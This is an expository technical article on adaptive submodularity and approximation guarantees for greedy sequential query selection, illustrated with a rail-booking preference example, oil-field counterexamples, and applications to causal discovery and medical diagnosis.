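# Adaptive submodularity and guarantees for greedy sequential query selection

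## The problem of choosing questions one at a time

Sequential query selection is the problem of deciding what to ask next when each answer can change which questions are still worth asking. Doctors face it when they order tests, and experimenters face it when they plan measurements. Machine learning researchers call it active learning, where a program chooses the data it learns from. In preference learning, a system asks a person questions, often choices between two options, to work out what that person wants.

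Most such systems choose greedily. They score every available question by the benefit they expect from it alone, ask the best one, and use the answer to update the scores. Because this method ignores how one question might make a later one more useful, it does very badly on some problems. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) described a condition, a form of diminishing returns, under which greedy choice is provably close to the best possible plan.

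### Eight candidate reward functions

Suppose an assistant books train journeys for a person whose tastes it does not know. The person prefers morning or evening departures, window or aisle seats, and the fast or the scenic route. A journey earns one point for each preference it satisfies. This gives eight possible reward functions, which are rules that score every outcome by how much the person wants it. Each reward function is a hypothesis. Before asking any questions, the assistant assigns each hypothesis a probability of 1/8, and these probabilities are its prior.

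In each query, the person compares two journeys and says which is better. If the journeys differ only in departure time, the answer separates four hypotheses from the other four. Other queries split the hypotheses less evenly. For example, one query could compare a morning journey by the fast route in a window seat with an evening journey by the scenic route in an aisle seat, where the morning journey has a surcharge that lowers its score by two points. Only a person who likes mornings, windows and speed will choose the morning journey, so this query separates one hypothesis from the other seven.

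A realization is the complete list of answers that all possible queries would receive. If the person never errs, each hypothesis determines one realization, because anyone who knew the three tastes could fill in the whole list. A partial realization is the part of the list the assistant has seen, which consists of the queries asked so far and their answers. After the single answer "morning", four hypotheses remain consistent with the partial realization, and by Bayes' rule each has a posterior probability of 1/4.

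In Golovin and Krause's general version, the queries are items in a finite set E and the answers are the states of those items. A realization φ maps every item to a state, and a partial realization ψ does this only for the items already picked. The set-up assumes that the chooser knows the prior and that picking an item does not alter φ. The second assumption fails if a person forms a taste while answering questions about it.

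A policy is a rule that assigns to each partial realization either a next query or the instruction to stop. Golovin and Krause represent a policy as a decision tree. The root holds the empty partial realization and the first query. Each possible answer leads to a child node, which holds what the assistant knows at that point and what it will ask next, and a branch ends where the policy stops. Asking the rail passenger about time, seat and route in turn gives a tree three questions deep with eight leaves. The questions are the same along every branch of this tree, but a policy, unlike a questionnaire, can vary the next question depending on earlier answers. This freedom makes the number of possible trees enormous. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses a greedy rule instead to pick comparisons to show a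 person.

### What counts as a good policy

"Best" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean getting the highest expected value from a budget of k questions, where f(A, φ) is the value of having asked the set of queries A when the realization is φ. It can mean raising f to a quota Q under every realization with the fewest questions on average. Or it can mean reaching that quota with the fewest questions in the worst case, where the worst-case number is the depth of the deepest leaf in the tree.

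These goals can favour different policies. For example, the prior could instead give one hypothesis, the favourite, probability 0.65 and each of the other seven 0.05, with a comparison available for every split the assistant might want. One policy always divides the remaining hypotheses in half by number. Another asks about the favourite first and, if it is ruled out, divides the remaining seven as evenly as it can.

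| | Equal halves | Favourite first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one hypothesis remains after three questions | 100% | 70% |
| Expected questions until one remains | 3 | 2 |
| Questions in the worst case | 3 | 4 |

Asking about the favourite takes a third fewer questions on average, but does worse on the other two measures. If the budget were one question instead of three, it would also do better on the measure in the top row, by 65% to 0%.

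A guarantee for the greedy policy always compares it with the best policy for one stated objective, so a theorem about the expected number of questions does not limit the longest branch of the tree. The greedy policy may also need many questions despite the guarantee, because an approximation ratio is only the factor by which an algorithm can fall short of the optimum. If the optimal policy needs a hundred questions and the ratio is two, the greedy policy may need as many as two hundred.

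The greedy policy also depends on the choice of objective f. At each step, it computes each query's expected marginal benefit, which is the expected increase in f given the answers so far, and selects the query with the largest. If queries differ in cost, it selects the query with the largest ratio of benefit to cost.

### Entropy and information gain

A common choice is to reward the reduction of uncertainty. The entropy of a set of hypotheses θ with probabilities p(θ) is

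H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ),

measured in bits. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, four have 2, and a single certain one has 0. The information gain of a query is the expected fall in entropy from its answer, and it equals the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis. Under the uniform prior, the two kinds of rail query compare as follows:

- the four–four split gains 3 − 2 = 1 bit;
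- the one–seven split gains 3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × log₂ 7) ≈ 0.54 bits.

A policy that greedily maximizes information gain would ask about the departure time, the seat, or the route, and would not ask the question with the surcharge.

Mutual information is symmetric, and Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, put the symmetry to use. For an answer y they computed the gain as

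H(y) − E[H(y | θ)],

the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the true hypothesis. The number is the same as before, but the entropies now concern a yes-or-no answer, not a possibly infinite collection of hypotheses. The saving is large in practice. The original form needs a fresh posterior for every candidate query and every answer it might receive, while the rearranged form works from the current posterior alone. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the same formula to a decision-maker's choice between two options, with θ standing for the weights in that person's utility function.

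The subtracted term keeps the rule from favouring questions just because their answers are noisy. When the passenger chooses between two identical journeys, the answer is a coin toss, so H(y) is as high as it can be. Someone who knew all the passenger's tastes would be just as uncertain, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero. A rule that used only H(y) would score this question highly. Houlsby and colleagues point to toy demonstrations of that failure, in which the learner repeatedly queries the places where answers are noisiest.

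Information gain is only one of several possible objectives. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) lists mean-squared error and prediction error as alternatives. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) credits Wilde and colleagues with showing that minimizing entropy may be the wrong aim when the learner has a different goal. For example, if every train on the passenger's line has only aisle seats, learning the passenger's seat preference would not help the rail assistant improve the booking.

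### Answers with errors in them

People do not answer comparisons perfectly, least of all when the options are close. The usual model of this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. In its logistic form, a person with reward function r prefers option a to option b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

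The probability that a passenger chooses the better of two options depends only on the difference in reward. It is 1/2 when the options are equally good and approaches 1 as the gap widens. For a passenger who likes mornings, a morning journey has a reward one point higher than an otherwise identical evening journey, so the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 for the morning train and 0.27 for the evening train.

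Errors at that rate reduce the question's information gain from 1 bit to 0.16. The answer "morning" no longer eliminates any hypotheses. It raises the probability of each of the four morning hypotheses from 0.125 to about 0.18 and lowers that of each of the other four to about 0.07. The reduction depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. If each taste were worth three points, the same passenger would answer correctly about 95% of the time, and the question would yield 0.72 bits.

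Houlsby and colleagues used a similar model that adds Gaussian noise to the person's valuation of each option, replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution. Under either model, a realization has to list the answers the person would actually give, including any mistakes. A hypothesis therefore no longer determines the realization; it only makes some realizations more likely than others.

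### Diminishing returns in fixed sets

The guarantees for greedy questioning descend from older theorems about choosing a set of items all at once. Let f give a value to every subset of some collection. The function f is submodular if, whenever A is contained in B and the item e lies outside B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

Adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. The function is monotone if adding an item never lowers the value.

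Coverage is the standard example. Suppose a railway company has three survey forms and wants to cover six topics. Form X covers topics 1, 2 and 3, form Y covers 4, 5 and 6, and form Z covers 2, 3, 4 and 5. The value of a set of forms is the number of different topics its forms cover. X adds three topics if the company chooses it first, but only topic 1 if the company has already chosen Z.

When choosing two forms, the greedy algorithm first takes Z, which covers four topics, and then X or Y, which adds one more for a total of five. The best pair, X and Y, covers six. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for a monotone submodular function that gives the empty set a value of zero, k greedy picks achieve at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value possible with k items. This bound is 75% for two items and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows.

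The proof is short. At any stage, adding all k items of the best set to the current one would close the whole gap to the optimum. By submodularity, the items' individual gains, each measured from the current set, add up to at least that gap, so some item closes at least 1/k of it, and the greedy pick closes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. In the survey example, the gap starts at 6, so the first pick must close at least 3, and Z closes 4. The gap is then 2, so the second pick must close at least 1, and X closes exactly 1. Golovin and Krause cite a 1998 result by Feige that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

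The companion theorem, from Wolsey's *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem* (1982), limits how many items greedy selection needs to reach a quota. If f takes only whole-number values, greedy selection needs at most 1 + ln m times the smallest possible number of items, where m is the largest value of any single item. In the example, the greedy algorithm needs three forms to cover all six topics, where two would do. Here m is 4, so the factor is about 2.39. For plain coverage problems, algnotes' online notes *Set Cover / greedy algorithm* give a slightly tighter factor, the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This is about 2.08 for m = 4, which would allow at most four forms.

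A count of topics meets the whole-number condition, but an assistant's progress towards knowing a passenger's tastes is a matter of probabilities, which do not. For submodular functions that fail the condition, Wolsey proved several weaker bounds, one of which depends on the gains the greedy algorithm makes as it runs. Algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* calls these bounds not fully satisfying. Both theorems also assume that the value of a set is known before anyone picks from it. The value of a question depends on the answers that came before it, so extending either bound to policies requires a new definition of diminishing returns.

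## Adaptive submodularity and the guarantee for a fixed number of questions

Golovin and Krause define diminishing returns for policies through the expected marginal benefit, which for an item e after a partial realization ψ is

Δ(e | ψ) = E[ f(dom(ψ) ∪ {e}, Φ) − f(dom(ψ), Φ) | Φ ∼ ψ ].

Here dom(ψ) is the set of items already picked and Φ is the unknown realization. The condition Φ ∼ ψ limits the average to realizations that agree with the answers so far.

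The objective f is adaptive monotone if Δ(e | ψ) ≥ 0 for every item e and every partial realization ψ that can occur, so that another question never lowers the objective on average. It is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ, and possibly more, and e is not yet among the items in ψ′. A question's expected benefit never rises as answers come in, whatever the answers are.

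On the right side of this inequality, the set of picked items is larger and the extra answers have shifted the probabilities. If only one realization is possible, the probabilities cannot shift, and the condition becomes ordinary submodularity. The original definition, in Golovin and Krause's 2010 paper, compared whole decision trees. It required that moving a layer of questions closer to the root never reduce what that layer contributes. The same paper proves that the two forms are equivalent, and the one with Δ is easier to check.

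### Checking the definition on the rail passenger

Take the eight equally likely hypotheses about the rail passenger, and let the objective be the prior probability of the hypotheses that the answers have ruled out. It starts at 0 and reaches 7/8 when one hypothesis remains. Suppose a query has two possible answers, and the remaining hypotheses that predict them have prior probabilities a and b. The first answer arrives with probability a/(a + b) and rules out b, while the second arrives with probability b/(a + b) and rules out a. The expected marginal benefit is therefore

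Δ = 2ab / (a + b).

This quantity increases with both a and b. Reliable answers only remove hypotheses, so a and b never increase, and neither does the benefit. Golovin and Krause prove the same result for queries with more than two answers, so the removed probability is an adaptive submodular objective.

Information gain behaves differently. Consider the query about the morning journey with a surcharge, which singles out passengers who like mornings, windows and speed:

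| Answers so far | Expected probability removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.54 bits |
| Morning | 0.19 | 0.81 bits |
| Morning, window | 0.13 | 1 bit |

Each answer in the table brings the query closer to splitting the remaining probability evenly, so the query's information gain rises. The probability it can remove still falls, because less is left. With this prior and this query available, the removed probability is adaptive submodular but information gain is not, so a guarantee that relies on adaptive submodularity does not cover an assistant that maximizes information gain.

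### The same objective under two priors

Adaptive submodularity depends on the prior as well as the objective. In a counterexample from Golovin and Krause, the items are either all 1 or all 0, with equal probability, and the objective counts the 1s among the items picked. For example, a company might drill in an oil field that is either productive everywhere or dry everywhere, and want to drill as many productive wells as possible.

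Each well adds 1 to the count if the field is productive and 0 if it is dry, however many wells the company has already drilled. The objective is therefore submodular in every realization. But each well has an expected benefit of 1/2 before any drilling, and after one productive well, each remaining well has an expected benefit of 1, so the objective is not adaptive submodular.

Suppose instead that each well is productive with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Finding one productive well is then no evidence about the next, whose expected benefit stays at 1/2, so the condition holds. The objective and each well's chance of being productive are the same as before, and only the correlation between wells has changed.

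Golovin and Krause prove that if the items' states are independent and the value is a monotone submodular function of the picked items together with their states, then the objective is adaptive submodular. Their proof pairs each realization that fits the shorter partial realization with one that fits the longer, so that both give every unpicked item the same state. Submodularity then implies that, within each pair, an unpicked item adds no more value to the larger collection than to the smaller one. The result covers networks of sensors that fail independently, a problem that Asadpour and colleagues had solved in 2008 for sensors that either work perfectly or fail completely.

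Assuming independence is of little use when the items are questions to a person, because an assistant can learn someone's tastes from a few answers only if those answers are correlated with the answers to other questions. Adaptive submodularity then has to come from a suitable objective, such as the removed probability.

The greedy policy can be far from optimal when the condition fails. It loses nothing in the single oil field, where all wells are alike, but suppose the company has a budget of 100 wells and more options:

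- 100 separate fields with 100 wells each, where each field has a 10% chance of being productive throughout and otherwise is dry;
- 100 other wells, each certain to yield 0.11 of what a productive well yields.

The greedy policy always drills a well with a guaranteed yield, because 0.11 exceeds 0.10, and ends with a total of 11. A policy that tries one field after another until it strikes oil, then stays there, has an expected total of about 91. Golovin and Krause also show that, without adaptive submodularity, there are problems on which no efficient algorithm performs well, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

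It is easy to misjudge whether a problem is adaptive submodular. In 2010, Golovin and Krause claimed that one problem was, but they later retracted the claim. In that problem, a company gives a product to selected people in a social network, who may influence others, and the objective is the number of people reached. The company sees only whether each selected person influenced their direct contacts. Suppose Ann always influences Bea, and Bea influences Carl with probability 1 − ε. Once the company has selected Ann, selecting Carl adds only ε on average, because he will almost certainly be reached anyway. If the company then selects Bea and sees that she failed to influence Carl, selecting him adds 1. His expected benefit has risen after a further observation, which adaptive submodularity rules out. The claim still holds if the company sees everyone whom each selected person eventually reaches.

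### The theorem and its proof

Let f_avg(π) be the expected value of a policy π, averaged over the prior. Golovin and Krause prove that if f is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, the greedy policy with ℓ questions has an expected value of more than

(1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) × f_avg(π*),

where π* is any policy that asks at most k questions. With equal budgets, greedy choice therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible expected value. With twice as many questions as the best policy, it achieves at least 86%, and with three times as many, 95%. The comparison includes every decision tree k questions deep, even those that are too large for anyone to find. Fixed sets are the special case with a single realization, so Feige's hardness result rules out a better constant for any efficient algorithm.

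The proof follows the one for fixed sets. Let OPT be the expected value of π*, and let g(i) be the expected value of the greedy policy after i questions. Suppose we run the greedy policy for i questions, reaching the partial realization ψ, and then run π* from its first question without using the answers in ψ. The combined policy selects every question that π* would have selected alone, so by adaptive monotonicity its expected value is at least OPT.

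The next step limits what π* can add after ψ. Let w(e) be the probability that π* asks question e. By the time it does so, the answers on record include all those in ψ, so by adaptive submodularity e adds at most Δ(e | ψ) on average. Because π* asks at most k questions, the probabilities w(e) add up to at most k. The total that π* adds is therefore at most

Σ w(e) Δ(e | ψ) ≤ k × max Δ(e | ψ).

The greedy policy's next question has exactly this largest benefit. Averaging over every ψ that the greedy policy might have reached after i questions gives

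OPT ≤ g(i) + k × (g(i + 1) − g(i)).

Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT, as with fixed sets. After ℓ questions, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^ℓ × OPT, which is less than e^(−ℓ/k) × OPT.

The second step fails in the oil field example. Before the company has tried any of the uncertain fields, each well in them has an expected benefit of 0.1. Under a policy that explores, the company drills most of its wells later, when it knows they are productive and each adds 1.

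The theorem guarantees 63% only on average over the prior, so the assistant may do much worse for an individual with unusual tastes.

Golovin and Krause extend the result to questions with different costs, where the budgets ℓ and k are total costs. In this version, if the remaining budget covers only 90% of the cost of the policy's last question, the policy asks that question with probability 0.9. Under a strict limit, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the budget is 10, one question costs 1 and adds a benefit of 2, and another costs 10 and adds a benefit of 10. The greedy policy starts with the first question because it has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, and the remaining budget of 9 is then too small for the second. It ends with a benefit of 2 instead of 10. For fixed sets, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes a remedy that Sviridenko published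 in 2004. The algorithm runs the greedy rule from every starting set of up to three items that fits the budget and keeps the best result, which restores the factor of 1 − 1/e.

### When the greedy choice is only approximate

A real system may be unable to find the query with the largest benefit. There may be too many candidates to check, or it may have to estimate the benefits. Golovin and Krause allow for this with a factor α ≥ 1. If the policy always picks a query with at least 1/α of the largest available benefit, each question closes at least 1/(αk) of the gap, and the guarantee becomes

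1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk)).

For α = 2 and equal budgets, this is 39%. Doubling the number of questions brings it back to 63%.

The same formula covers some errors in the prior. Suppose the system's probability for every realization lies between c and d times the true probability. The query with the largest benefit under the system's probabilities then has at least c/d of the largest true benefit, so the guarantee holds with α = d/c. If the system's probabilities can be as low as half or as high as double the true ones, α is 4. The guarantee for equal budgets then falls to 22%, and restoring it to 63% takes four times as many questions. If the system gives probability zero to a realization that can occur, c is zero and there is no guarantee.

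Another version of the theorem allows for a fixed error. If each chosen query has a benefit within ε of the largest, then the greedy policy's expected value after ℓ questions is at least

(1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) × OPT − ℓε.

This form suits systems that estimate benefits by sampling. Such a system draws realizations from its current posterior, computes how much a query would raise f in each, and averages the results. With enough samples, the error is small with high probability.

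A small error can still make the later questions useless. If ten questions each halve the probability of the remaining hypotheses, the first removes half of the original total, but the tenth removes only 1/1,024 of it. An error of 0.001 per question lowers the bound by only 0.01 in total, but it is large enough to let the system choose a tenth question that removes nothing.

### Measuring the gap and saving computation

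The 63% figure is a bound for the worst problem that meets the conditions. On a particular problem, the system can often compute a better bound as it asks questions. The proof's argument shows that a policy with k questions can add at most the sum of the k largest current benefits to what the system already has. This limit applies however the system chose its earlier questions.

Suppose the rail assistant can ask only about departure time, seat and route, and has a budget of three questions. Before it asks anything, each question has an expected benefit of 1/2. These sum to an upper bound of 1.5, which is uninformative because the objective cannot exceed 7/8. After one answer, the assistant has removed 1/2 and each of the other two questions has an expected benefit of 1/4, so the bound is 1. After two answers, it has removed 3/4 and the last question has an expected benefit of 1/8, so the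 bound is 7/8. The assistant will reach this value with its third question, so no policy could have done better.

In this example, the limits are the same whatever the passenger answers. In general they vary with the answers, and each is valid only on average. Taking the smallest limit from a run could therefore underestimate the optimum, so Golovin and Krause averaged the limits over the run in their experiments. They also had to assume that no possible answer lowers the expected value already achieved. The experiments simulated unreliable sensors using readings from 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory and 357 traffic sensors on a California highway. The computed limits on the optimum were tighter than the one the theorem implies.

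Adaptive submodularity also saves computation. A simple greedy program recalculates the benefit of every remaining query after each answer. Lazy evaluation, which Minoux proposed for fixed sets in 1978, avoids most of this work. The program sorts the queries by their old benefits. Since benefits never rise, each old figure is an upper limit on the current one. The program updates the top figure, and if it still exceeds all the others, it can choose that query without updating the rest. For example, if the top query's benefit drops from 0.30 to 0.25 and the next old figure is 0.20, the program can choose the top query.

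In the sensor experiments, lazy evaluation reduced the number of calculations by a factor of about 3.5 to 7 on the temperature data and 30 to 38 on the traffic data. The savings grew with the size of the problem. They also grew when sensors failed more often, because a failed sensor leaves the earlier figures correct. Without adaptive submodularity, lazy evaluation can choose the wrong query. In the oil fields, a productive well raises the expected benefit of its neighbours from 0.1 to 1, but lazy evaluation would still rank them last because it relies on the earlier figures.

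### What 63% of the value means

How good 63% is depends on the objective. For the independent oil wells, it means 63% as many productive wells, but for the removed probability, it can mean that the system has learned very little.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and the best policy asks ten questions that each split the remaining hypotheses exactly in half. It identifies the right hypothesis and removes 1 − 2^(−10), or 99.9%, of the probability. A policy with 63% of that value removes about 63.2% on average and leaves 36.8%, or about 377 hypotheses. If the number left is the same for every sequence of answers, the policy has gained

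log₂(1,024 / 377) ≈ 1.4 bits,

out of the ten it needed.

This is because the early questions provide most of the value. The first question removes half of the probability and the second removes another quarter. A policy that asked these two questions and then eight useless ones would remove 75% of the probability, well above the guarantee, but would still leave 256 hypotheses.

Extra questions improve the guarantee slowly. With twenty questions, it ensures a gain of only about 2.9 bits, and even with seventy, it allows nearly two hypotheses to remain on average. The greedy policy may do far better. If the ten even splits are the only queries available, it will ask all of them and match the optimal policy. But we can infer little from the theorem alone about how soon a greedy system will identify the right hypothesis. That requires a separate bound on the number of questions it needs to reach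 a goal.

### Two recent applications

Recent work has applied the theorem to scientific experiments and medical diagnosis. In each case, the researchers had to choose their objective and assumptions carefully to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2025), in *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models*, choose experiments to find out which variables in a system cause which others, even when the system has feedback loops. Passive observation narrows the possibilities to a class of causal graphs that would all produce the same data. Each experiment takes control of one variable, which reveals that variable's direct causes and eliminates every graph that gives it different ones. The objective is the number of graphs eliminated, which corresponds to the removed probability in the rail example, with graphs as the hypotheses.

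To prove that the objective is adaptive submodular, Sharifian and colleagues assume that

- the effects are linear and the noise terms are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian;
- each experiment completely replaces the variable's usual causes;
- all graphs in the class are equally likely at the start.

If the graphs are not equally probable, the number eliminated may not be adaptive submodular, although the removed probability still is. Suppose that, of 101 graphs, one has probability 0.98, another has 0.01, and the other 99 share the remaining 0.01. An experiment that separates the second graph from the other 100 eliminates about two graphs on average. If an earlier experiment rules out the most probable graph, the second graph's probability rises to one half, and the same experiment eliminates 50 on average, an increase that adaptive submodularity does not allow.

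The class may contain too many graphs to list, so Sharifian and colleagues estimate each experiment's benefit from randomly sampled graphs. They prove that with 10,000 independent samples, the estimated share of graphs an experiment would eliminate is within 0.03 of the true share with 95% probability. In simulations on random graphs, their policy needed fewer experiments than choosing variables at random or choosing the most connected ones. The number it needed was close to a theoretical minimum, the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one from every feedback loop.

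*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to medical image diagnosis. Its system asks a separate model about one visible finding at a time, such as an irregular streak in a skin lesion, and the model may answer wrongly or abstain. The paper treats the model's full list of answers for an image, including any errors, as the realization. The model must therefore give the same answer whenever it is asked the same question about the same image, but its errors need not be independent. The paper also replaces information gain, which has no general guarantee for a fixed budget, with an objective that rewards separating cases with different diagnoses.

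The system must learn to estimate each question's benefit from data. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues show that if every estimate is within ε of the true benefit, estimation errors lower the guaranteed value by at most 2kε over k questions. The factor of two is there because the system may overestimate one question by ε and underestimate a better one by ε, so the question it picks can be up to 2ε worse than the best one.

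On a dataset of knee X-rays with ten possible findings, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues computed the exact optimal policy. Greedy choice with exact benefits came within 0.25% of the optimum for every budget, and with learned estimates it reached at least 98.9% of the optimum. These percentages compare values of the objective, and the optimal policy receives the same imperfect answers. They do not show how many questions the system needs for a reliable diagnosis, and the paper leaves a guarantee for stopping at a target error rate to future work.

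## How many questions greedy needs to reach a goal

A system that must reach its conclusion with certainty cannot fix the number of questions in advance. It keeps asking until its objective f reaches a quota Q. In Golovin and Krause's version of this problem, called minimum-cost coverage, a policy may stop only when f has reached Q in every realization that still fits the answers. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost, which is the expected number of questions if each question costs 1.

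A policy can sometimes reach the quota before the answers prove that it has. Suppose exactly one of two parts in a machine is faulty, and the technician cannot test the machine until she has reassembled it. Replacing the first part may fix the fault, but she has to replace the second as well to be certain. An instance is self-certifying if, whenever f reaches its maximum in the true realization, the answers received so far prove it. Golovin and Krause show that an instance is self-certifying if f depends only on the answers received and has the same maximum in every realization. For example, with the rail passenger's eight equally likely hypotheses, the assistant can see when the removed probability reaches its maximum of 7/8.

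The bounds also depend on η, the smallest gap that can remain between f and the goal Q before the goal is reached, so any value of f above Q − η must equal Q. If f takes only whole-number values, η is 1. For the rail passenger, Q is 7/8. An unfinished policy has at least two hypotheses left and has removed at most 6/8, so η is 1/8 and Q/η is 7.

### From a budget to a quota

For fixed sets, a quota bound follows from the budget bound. If the best set has k items, the gap after ℓ greedy picks is less than e^(−ℓ/k) × Q. Once ℓ reaches k ln(Q/η), the gap is less than η, so it must be zero. Because ℓ must be a whole number, greedy selection needs at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times as many items as the best set.

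For policies, the same calculation bounds only the average gap. If one of 1,000 equally likely realizations still has a gap of 100η, it adds 0.1η to the average, so the average can be well below η while some people still have questions to answer. The optimal policy also has no single k, because it may stop early on some branches and late on others.

There is a simple remedy if the aim is to minimize the worst-case number of questions. Let k be the depth of the deepest leaf in the best decision tree, and let δ be the probability of the least likely realization. After k ln(Q/(δη)) greedy questions, the average gap is less than δη. An unfinished realization would have a gap of at least η and a probability of at least δ, so it would add at least δη to the average by itself. No realization can therefore be unfinished. This gives a factor of

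1 + ln(Q/(δη)),

which Golovin and Krause prove for every adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular objective. The maximum may differ between realizations, in which case Q stands for its average.

A very small δ can make this bound useless. If 20 sensors each fail independently with probability 0.05, the least likely realization is that all 20 fail, which has probability 0.05^20, so ln(1/δ) alone is about 60. A factor of 60 is uninformative when there are only 20 items. The bound is more informative when the realizations are few and similar in probability. Since the worst case does not depend on the prior, Golovin and Krause suggest that a designer without a strong prior choose one that is as uniform as possible while keeping the objective adaptive submodular.

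### A claim about expected cost and its corrections

The expected cost has proved much harder to bound. In the 2011 journal version of their paper, Golovin and Krause claimed a factor of 1 + ln(Q/η) for self-certifying instances, the same as for fixed sets. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof. Golovin and Krause revised the paper that year and replaced the factor with its square, (1 + ln(Q/η))². When Q/η is 1,000, the revision raises the factor from 7.9 to 62.5.

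The revised theorem also requires stronger conditions, including that no possible answer lowers the expected value of f. Adaptive monotonicity only requires that a question not lower it on average. Golovin and Krause left open whether the original factor was correct.

In *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019) found another error, in Golovin and Krause's claim that an adaptive submodular objective stays adaptive submodular when capped at a constant. If this were true, a designer could lower the quota, for example to 90% of the maximum, without checking the condition again. In the counterexample, items x and y each show heads or tails with equal probability. Either item alone is worth 1. Together they are worth 2 if they match and 0 if they differ. A third item, z, always adds 1.

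This objective is adaptive submodular, but it loses this property when capped at 1. After x alone, the capped value is already 1, so z adds nothing. If y then fails to match x, the value falls to 0 and z adds 1, so the benefit of z has risen after an observation.

Esfandiari and colleagues then proved a new bound on the expected cost without the stronger conditions. Suppose the best policy asks K questions on average, and let n be the number of available queries. The greedy policy asks at most

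(K + 1) × ln(nQ/η) + 1

questions on average. To deal with the varying length of the branches, they consider a greedy policy that stops when no remaining question has an expected benefit above some threshold. They set the threshold so that this policy asks ℓ questions on average, and show that it achieves at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/(K+1)) of the best policy's value.

With ℓ = (K + 1) ln(nQ/η), the average gap is at most η/n. An unfinished realization has a gap of at least η, so a realization is unfinished with probability at most 1/n. If the greedy policy continues in those cases, it asks at most n more questions, which adds at most one question to the average.

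Esfandiari and colleagues describe this result as a proof of Golovin and Krause's conjecture. It shows that the factor is logarithmic, but the factor also depends on n, unlike in the conjectured bound. If the queries differ in cost, the factor depends on the largest cost as well. They also show that a similar bound holds when the policy selects queries in a small number of batches.

### Independent answers

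*Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) used a different method to analyse the greedy policy when each item's state is independent of the others, as with sensors that fail separately. For whole-number objectives, the policy's factor is k(1 + ln R), where k is now the number of states an item can have and R is the largest value of any single item. After the flaw in Golovin and Krause's proof came to light, *Revisiting the Approximation Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover* filled in the details of a key step in this analysis and extended the result to objectives that are not whole numbers.

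In *A Tight Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021), Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy then proved that the factor 1 + ln(Q/η), which Golovin and Krause had first claimed, holds for independent items. For whole-number objectives, the factor is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/Q. This factor is hard to improve because the problem includes covering a list of topics with fixed sets as a special case, and Dinur and Steurer proved in 2014 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln Q for that case unless P = NP.

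The 2013 bound is still better on some problems. If each item has two possible states and no item is worth more than 2, the 2013 factor is 2(1 + ln 2), or about 3.4, however large Q is. With Q = 1,000, Hellerstein and colleagues' factor is 7.9, or 7.5 in the harmonic version.

None of these results covers an assistant that learns a person's tastes, because the answers it relies on are correlated.

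### A factor of four for correlated answers

Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved that the expected cost of the greedy policy is at most

4 × (1 + ln(Q/η))

times the optimum, even when the answers are correlated. The factor depends neither on the number of queries nor on their costs.

The proof compares the probability that each policy is still running at a given time, where time means the cost spent so far. Let a(t) be this probability for the greedy policy and o(t) for the optimal policy. The area under each curve is the policy's expected cost. For example, if a policy finishes after one question half the time and after three questions otherwise, its curve has height 1 up to time 1 and height 1/2 from time 1 to time 3. The area is 2, which is the average number of questions.

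In the proof, each question's score is its expected benefit divided by both its cost and the remaining gap, Q − f. The gap is the same for all candidates at any moment, so the greedy policy always picks the question with the highest score. Al-Thani and colleagues bound the total score from above and below.

The upper limit comes from adding up, for a single realization, the share of the remaining gap that each question closes. If Q is 4 and every question closes one unit, the sum is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.08. In general, the sum is at most L = 1 + ln(Q/η), which is 2.39 here. Only realizations that are unfinished at time t contribute to the score after t, so the expected total score from t onwards is at most L × a(t).

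For the lower limit, suppose the greedy policy is unfinished at time t. Run the optimal policy from its first question, ignoring the earlier answers, but stop it before its cost exceeds s = t/(2L). In every realization where the optimal policy finishes within this budget, it closes the whole remaining gap. By adaptive submodularity and the greedy choice, none of its questions can have a higher expected score than the question the greedy policy is asking at time t. The greedy score multiplied by s is therefore at least the probability that the optimal policy finishes. Averaged over all the states the greedy policy might be in, the score at time t is at least

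(a(t) − o(s)) / s.

Combining the two bounds and integrating over all t gives A ≥ 2A − 4L × O, where A is the expected cost of the greedy policy and O is that of the optimal policy. Therefore, A ≤ 4L × O.

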